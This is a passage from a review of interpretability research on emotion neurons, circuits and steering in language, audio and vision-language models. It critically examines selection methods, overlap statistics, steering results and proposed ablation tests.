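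The task also affects where emotion neurons appear. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Omni repeat neutral speech in an emotional voice. The neurons they selected clustered in layers 11 to 15.

Finding emotion neurons takes little data. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026), the effects of switching off or amplifying the neurons stopped growing once about 50 correctly labelled clips per emotion were used to find them. Neurons found with one collection of clips also tend to affect the same emotion in another collection, though unevenly, and least reliably for neutral speech.

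### Why selectivity looks cleaner than in text

The rule used to select neurons probably explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both used entropy to select neurons in their work on text. On speech, entropy found selective neurons only in Audio Flamingo 3, while contrast and mean deviation found them in all three models using the same clips.

However, entropy may have done badly because of how the researchers applied it. In the study of emotional voices, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues first removed the least active neurons and formed a pool of low-entropy ones, five times as large as a single list. For each emotion, they then selected the pool's most active neurons. A neuron active on half the tokens for both anger and frustration would therefore rank above one active on a tenth of the tokens for anger alone. If the recognition study did the same, selecting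 by activity may have contributed as much to the poor result as entropy did. The most direct test would be to apply the contrast rule to the dialogues of Lee and colleagues.

The contrast rule finds selective neurons for emotion in faces as well as in tone of voice. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues switched off the neurons for a target expression in Gemma-4-12B, recognition of that expression fell by 25.8 points, while recognition of the others rose by 2.5. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, recognition of the target expression fell by about 10 points and recognition of the others rose by less than 1.

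Tone of voice is not always an easy cue for these models either. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), Baichuan-Omni labelled 69 per cent of angry items "neutral" when it received only the audio, and 79 per cent when it received only the text. But voices and faces display an emotion, whereas a sentence about a housemate with a knife only describes what might cause one. Neurons may be more selective when the model doesn't have to infer the emotion from a situation.

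The number of labels is similar, with five here and six in the study by Lee and colleagues. The choice of labels could matter more, because the speech tests leave out disgust, which shares many neurons with anger in text. IEMOCAP includes a similar pair, anger and frustration, and its contrast neurons harmed the target emotion by 13 to 15 points more than the others. The other two collections range from 8 to 23 points, but an average over five emotions could hide poor separation of anger and frustration.

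Neurons chosen using speech also affect how the model recognizes facial expressions. Switching off the neurons for one emotion lowered recognition of the matching expression by 5 to 18 points, with little effect on the others. The anger neurons, for example, may represent anger however it is expressed. But in both tasks the model finishes by matching its input to one of the same five emotion words, so the shared neurons could instead be involved in that matching.

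### Why no single list contains "the" emotion neurons

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues applied the contrast rule separately to speech in eight languages, including English, Amharic and Urdu. They compared the resulting lists of neurons by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was mostly below 0.10. Two lists of 1,000 neurons with a similarity of 0.10 share about 180, which is far more than the 5 expected by chance but less than a fifth of each list.

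The full rankings agree somewhat better, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, and up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. The lists can still overlap little because each contains only the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. A neuron ranked 0.4 per cent from the top for English and 0.6 per cent from the top for Urdu appears only on the English list, although its selectivity hardly differs between the two languages.

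The differences may come from the recordings rather than the languages, since each language is represented by a single collection with its own speakers, recording conditions and mix of acted and natural emotion. Lists of neurons can differ about as much within one language. For the English voices, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues made one list using examples that a classifier had approved and another using examples that people had approved. The two lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.118, ranging from 0.071 for surprise to 0.217 for anger. Yet amplifying the neurons on either list made the model's speech match the target emotion more often, by 4.3 and 3.2 points according to the same classifier. The neurons on both lists were also distributed across the layers in much the same way.

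A list is therefore better understood as a sample of the neurons that favour an emotion. If switching off the listed neurons harms recognition of anger, some of them matter for anger, but many unlisted neurons may matter just as much. A lack of overlap between two studies' lists doesn't show that either study is wrong, and a neuron's absence from a list is poor evidence that it has no role in the emotion. Researchers making claims about individual neurons should repeat the selection on different examples and report which neurons are selected again.

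### From "killing" to "angry" in a vision-language model

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced how the emotion in a picture affects a story written by Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. The pictures showed people, animals, cartoon characters and emojis expressing happiness, sadness, anger or fear, and an image generator made a neutral copy of each. Qwen received either the original or the copy with a neutral text, such as "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", and continued the story. A language model then extracted the emotions in the continuation.

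The researchers copied hidden states from runs with the emotional picture into runs with the neutral one. The most effective position changed with depth:

| Layers | Proposed stage | Most effective position | Gain in target emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Adaptation of the picture to the language model | Picture tokens | 15.0% |
| 8–18 | Aggregation of the emotion | Text of the prompt | 16.2% |
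| 19–35 | Execution, or writing the story | Last token | 17.3% |

We would expect a similar order for anything in the picture that affects the text, such as the colour of a coat, because the information starts at the picture tokens and has to reach the last token. The paper doesn't compare emotion with other features of this kind. In another test, with the word "hopeful", patching the prompt's text worked slightly better in the later layers than in the aggregation stage, although the text's influence should have been declining by then.

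For anger, masking the selected attention heads clearly weakened the emotion in the output, and restoring them in runs with a neutral picture brought it back. The same number of random heads had a negligible effect. The heads that mattered for the emotion at layer 19 differed between emotions, although sadness, anger and fear shared some. Those that mattered at the final layer were largely the same for all four emotions.

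Zhang and colleagues then used gradients to trace the heads' input back to feed-forward neurons. They associate neurons in the aggregation stage with causes of anger, such as "killing", and neurons in the execution stage with the state itself, such as "angry". They amplified these neurons by a factor of 1.5 but didn't switch them off. On one emotion benchmark, this raised the score from 53.9 to 59.1, while amplifying random neurons raised it to 55.0. In the 8B version of the model, the average gain over nine benchmarks was only 0.6 points, and three scores fell. Because the researchers amplified neurons from different stages together, the gains don't show that one stage feeds the next.

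Strengthening both the heads and the neurons hardly changed the 4B model's scores on general vision tests, so the intervention is fairly specific to emotion. Accuracy at recognising neutral pictures as neutral fell from 98.9 to 96.6 per cent.

This is only weak independent evidence that models move from representing a situation to representing an emotion. The order matches the three-phase account of Shu and colleagues, despite coming from a different model, kind of input and method. But the contrast between "killing" and "angry" rests on one visualisation of neurons for a single emotion. A bigger problem is that the two versions of each picture differ mainly in expression, because the image generator was told to remove smiles, frowns, tears and emotional symbols but keep the background. An angry face doesn't show what made the person angry, so a neuron linked to "killing" may reflect something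 the model associates with anger, not a cause it has found in the picture. Pictures of situations without faces, such as a house before and after a fire, would be a better test, especially if switching off the middle-layer neurons also weakened the late ones.

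## How models turn a chosen emotion into emotional text

When a user tells a model to sound angry, the emotion is already chosen and the model only has to write in that tone. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang and colleagues traced how Llama 3.2 3B does this to individual neurons and attention heads. They published it in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It is the fullest study so far of an emotion circuit, a set of components across the layers that together produce one emotional tone. The study concerns expression rather than inference, because the model never has to work out what anybody feels.

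### One event in six tones

The researchers built a dataset called SEV (Scenario-Event with Valence). It has 160 neutral first-person scenarios, 20 for each of eight everyday themes such as work, health and housing. Each scenario has a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. In one scenario, the narrator hands in a weekly report, and the manager praises it, acknowledges it or asks for it to be redone. The outcomes contain no emotion words and differ as little as possible.

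The model received each of the 480 texts six times, each time with an instruction to reply in a different emotion: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. It had to write angrily about praise as well as criticism, for example. This separates tone from events better than ordinary text does, since sad events and sad wording usually go together. Llama followed the instruction in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the emotion.

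### From directions to components

To isolate the chosen emotion, the researchers compared the six versions of each text at the last token of the prompt:

v(e) = average over texts of [h(e) − h̄]

Here h(e) is the activation under the instruction for emotion e, and h̄ is the average over all six instructions for the same text. Subtracting h̄ removes whatever the six versions share, including the event. The hidden states formed separate clusters for the six emotions from layer 9 of 28 onwards.

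The researchers then ranked the feed-forward neurons in each layer by their contribution to the emotion's direction:

cᵢ = aᵢ (wᵢ · v)

The activation of neuron i is aᵢ, and wᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state when its activation is 1. A neuron ranks high if it is strongly active and wᵢ points along v. The researchers zeroed each attention head and measured how much this weakened the emotion.

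They tested the top-ranked components in two ways. In the ablation test, they kept the instruction, zeroed the components and measured the emotion score, which is the projection of the activations onto v. In Llama, zeroing a few neurons per layer accounted for most of the drop in the score. In the enhancement test, they removed the instruction and added the typical activation difference for an emotion to the chosen components. Changing a few neurons or heads per layer was enough to raise the score sharply. Randomly chosen components had little effect in Llama.

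### A score that the chosen neurons are bound to change

The comparison with random neurons is less informative than it looks. A feed-forward sublayer's output is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over its neurons, so its projection onto v is the sum of the contributions cᵢ. Zeroing a neuron removes exactly cᵢ from that sum. Because the researchers chose the neurons with the largest contributions, zeroing them had to lower the sum more than zeroing random ones, whether or not the chosen neurons affect the tone of the text.

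What the arithmetic doesn't guarantee is that a few neurons should contribute so much. That is a real finding about Llama, but it seems weaker in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, on which the researchers repeated the tests. These are the changes in emotion score there, with the selected components averaged over the six emotions:

| Zeroed in each layer | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 neurons | −214 | −0.4 |
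| 32 neurons | −472 | −3.1 |
| 512 neurons | −807 | −41.7 |
| 1 head | −107 | −129 |
| 4 heads | −312 | −210 |
| 10 heads | −463 | −358 |

In Qwen, four neurons per layer produce only 27 per cent of the fall that 512 produce. Wang and colleagues say the pattern is the same as in Llama, but the effect builds up much more gradually in Qwen.

The evidence for the selected heads is weaker. Zeroing one random head per layer weakened the emotion more than zeroing the top-ranked one, and zeroing ten random heads weakened it 77 per cent as much as zeroing the ten selected ones. In Qwen, much of the reduction therefore seems to come from disrupting attention in general. The difference between selected and random heads was clearer in the enhancement test, where ten selected heads per layer raised the score by 171 on average, compared with 43 for ten random heads.

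### Assembling a circuit

A circuit also needs a rule for how many components to take from each part of the network. The 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B give 56 sublayers to compare. The researchers added a small push along the emotion's direction to each one in turn and measured how far the final hidden state moved along a reference direction, which they had averaged from layers 21 to 25:

importance = (shift along the reference direction) / (size of the push)

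This measure can be high even if no later layer uses the push. If the push travels up the residual stream unchanged and both directions have length 1, the importance equals their cosine similarity, which is at least 0.85 in the deeper layers. Only a value above the cosine similarity would show that later layers amplify the emotion. Because the measure divides by the size of the push, a sublayer that normally adds very little can also score as high as one that adds a lot.

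Each circuit is allotted 560 components, an average of ten per sublayer. Every sublayer gets a minimum number, and the rest are distributed in proportion to each sublayer's importance. The minimum keeps the early layers in the circuit, because attention can still use their activations while the model generates text.

### How well the circuits control tone

The researchers removed the instruction, added the activation differences to all the components of a circuit, and had the model reply. They compared this with giving the instruction in the prompt and with ordinary steering. A language model judged whether the tone of each reply matched the target emotion, and the researchers made some manual checks. The table gives the percentage of matches on a separate test set:

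| | Llama, prompt | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Qwen, prompt | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
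| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |

In Llama, circuit control succeeded in 99.65 per cent of cases, compared with 91.22 per cent for steering. The percentages imply 2,880 test replies, with 10 failures for the circuits and 253 for steering. Surprise accounts for 155 of the steering failures. A plain instruction failed about 30 times, so the circuits' advantage over it is small.

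In Qwen, the circuits' success rate averaged only 66 per cent, although the researchers used twice the strength. Success also depended on the event. The circuits produced anger in 7.5 per cent of replies to good outcomes and 39.4 per cent of replies to bad ones, and happiness in 100 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. The researchers set out to find a mechanism that sets the tone regardless of context, and these results are hard to reconcile with one.

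They suggest that steering fails for Qwen's negative emotions because safety training makes the model resist them. But the same model writes angrily 96 per cent of the time when asked, and its disgust circuit worked every time. Safety training could still be the cause, but only if it blocks steering without blocking prompting or the circuit method.

Other studies of the Qwen2.5 family are also evidence against a general resistance. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered the 1.5B model towards hostility and desperation. The activations of the instruction-tuned version moved about as far as those of the base version, although resistance from later training should have made them move less. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a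 time and asked them to report their own emotional state. At the most effective strength for each emotion, the target label ranked first in 29 of 88 layers for both anger and happiness, but in only 7 for fear, 7 for disgust and 6 for surprise. These results don't divide into negative and positive emotions, since anger was easy and surprise was hard. They are only indirect evidence about the failures in the 7B model, because naming an emotion is a different task from writing in its tone.

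### What the judge could miss

The judge had only to say, yes or no, whether the style matched the target. A reply full of exclamation marks could pass as surprise even if it made little sense. This matters because steering can make text incoherent, as it did when Jeong increased the steering strength tenfold in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the same model that Wang and colleagues used. The text's perplexity rose from 29 to 1,253.

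The circuit replies probably aren't that bad, since the researchers describe them as natural and checked some by hand. But a tone score doesn't measure how much the intervention reduces the quality of the text. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more informative test, in which people rate the intensity of six emotions from 0 to 7 and how comprehensible the text is. The comparison would be much stronger if people rated replies from the circuit, the prompt and steering this way, without knowing which method produced each one.

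### An emotion or an instruction

In their summary for ICML, Wang and colleagues argue that differences in activation can come only from the emotion mechanism, because the input texts contain no emotion words. But the instruction does contain one, so the objection that *Whether, Not Which* raises to emotion words applies to the prompts as a whole. The six versions of a text differ only in the emotion word, so the direction for anger may partly represent the presence of the word "anger" in the instruction.

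Even if the instruction is removed before the enhancement test, the direction may still represent that instruction. Adding the direction to the activations would then give the model the same instruction again, and the model would follow it as usual. That would also explain why circuits and prompts worked about equally well in Llama.

Research on other tasks makes this plausible. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes heads that carry a "function vector", a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding the summed output of such heads to an unrelated prompt can make a large model perform the task. Heads that carry "reply in anger" to the last token could work similarly.

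One check would be to find the directions with prompts that never name the emotion, such as a request for a reply in the voice of somebody whose bicycle has just been stolen. If the same neurons and heads ranked highest, they would be much more likely to represent anger itself. A second check would be to include the word without asking for the tone, as in "Reply neutrally and don't mention anger". A direction that was equally active on that prompt would represent the word.

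### What the shared heads suggest

The circuits for different emotions overlap by an average of 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for attention heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that each emotion has its own neurons, while shared attention pathways spread the emotional context. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their work on pictures, where the late heads were largely the same for all four emotions.

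However, a layer has far fewer heads than neurons to choose from, which makes overlap by chance much more likely. The following comparison assumes that a circuit takes ten components from every sublayer and that the overlap is a Jaccard similarity:

| | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Available in each layer | 24 | 8,192 |
| In each circuit | 10 | 10 |
| Shared by two random choices | 4.2 | 0.01 |
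| Shared according to the reported overlap | 6.2 | 1.1 |

The head circuits share about one and a half times as many components as expected by chance, while the neuron circuits share nearly 90 times as many. If the reported head overlap of 0.454 is instead the share of one circuit's heads that the other also contains, it is barely above the 0.417 expected by chance. These figures are rough because the real circuits take different numbers of components from different sublayers. The overlap expected by chance would be lower for a circuit with fewer heads per layer.

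Any sharing beyond chance could also come from the instruction. All six prompts put the emotion word in the same place, so a head that copies that word to the last token would belong to all six circuits, and probably also to a circuit for "reply in French" or "reply in rhyme". Testing such instructions would show whether the shared heads are specific to emotion.

### Whether inference uses the same components

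Models seem to infer and express emotion at similar depths. Tak and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers matters most for inference, and the clusters in SEV appear from layer 9 of 28. But many kinds of meaning become readable at around those depths, so the similarity is weak evidence that inference and expression share components.

The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues are better evidence of a shared representation. The same vectors respond to a user's situation, predict the tone of Claude's reply and, when added to the activations, make Claude write in that tone. Lin and colleagues also found their directions by having models read event descriptions from crowd-enVENT, yet these directions changed what the models reported about themselves. Separate components could still write to a shared direction, some when the model reads about a threat and others when a prompt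 asks for a frightened reply.

Comparing the directions found by reading with those found by writing hasn't settled whether models use separate representations of emotion for the two tasks. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong compared how each method arranges the emotions relative to one another. The two arrangements correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. But two sets of directions that both came from writing correlated even less, at 0.02 to 0.03, when Jeong changed eight settings such as the layer, text length and number of samples. The method is so sensitive to such settings that the low correlations are only weak evidence of separate representations.

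A model can also represent one emotion and express another. Bollepally and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B play a medical assistant and answer 200 opening messages. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity to the direction for the user's emotion was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. The drop was largest for "furious" and "angry", while replies to grateful users matched the emotion slightly better than the messages did. A calm reply to an angry user is often appropriate, so the drop doesn't mean the model failed to recognise the anger. It shows that the model doesn't simply carry the user's emotion into its reply, though the same components could be involved in representing both the user's anger and the assistant's calm.

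The most direct test would be to remove an expression circuit and see whether the model can still recognise the emotion. Researchers could take the fear circuit from SEV, replace its activations with their averages, and have Llama 3.2 3B label descriptions of frightening events that contain no emotion words. They should also do the reverse, by finding the components that matter for recognising fear, removing them, and asking for a frightened reply:

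| | Recognising fear without the expression circuit | Writing fearfully without the recognition components |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Worse | Worse |
| Separate components | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Expression builds on recognition | Unchanged | Worse |

The tests Zhao and colleagues ran between speech and faces are a template. They didn't rely on overlapping neuron lists, because the selection rule or a shared answer format can also produce overlap. As in their tests, the damage would have to be specific, so removing the fear circuit should harm fear recognition more than anger recognition, and more than removing random components does.

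In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to measure comprehension and production separately in language models but had to abandon the attempt. Both scores came from the model's next-token probabilities, and the probability of the target word accounted for most of the variation in each. The proposed experiment could fail in the same way. If removing the fear circuit lowers the probability of every fear-related word, the model will stop answering "fear" and stop writing fearfully, even if it still recognises the danger.

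Coded answers, with a different letter standing for fear in each prompt, would reduce this problem. Researchers could also train a probe on the intact model's hidden states and apply it after removing the circuit, to check whether the emotion is still readable. If the probe and the coded answers stayed accurate while the frightened tone disappeared, the circuit would be specific to expression. If the tone disappeared and both measures became inaccurate, but only for fear, the model would probably be using some of the same components to recognise fear and to write in a frightened voice.
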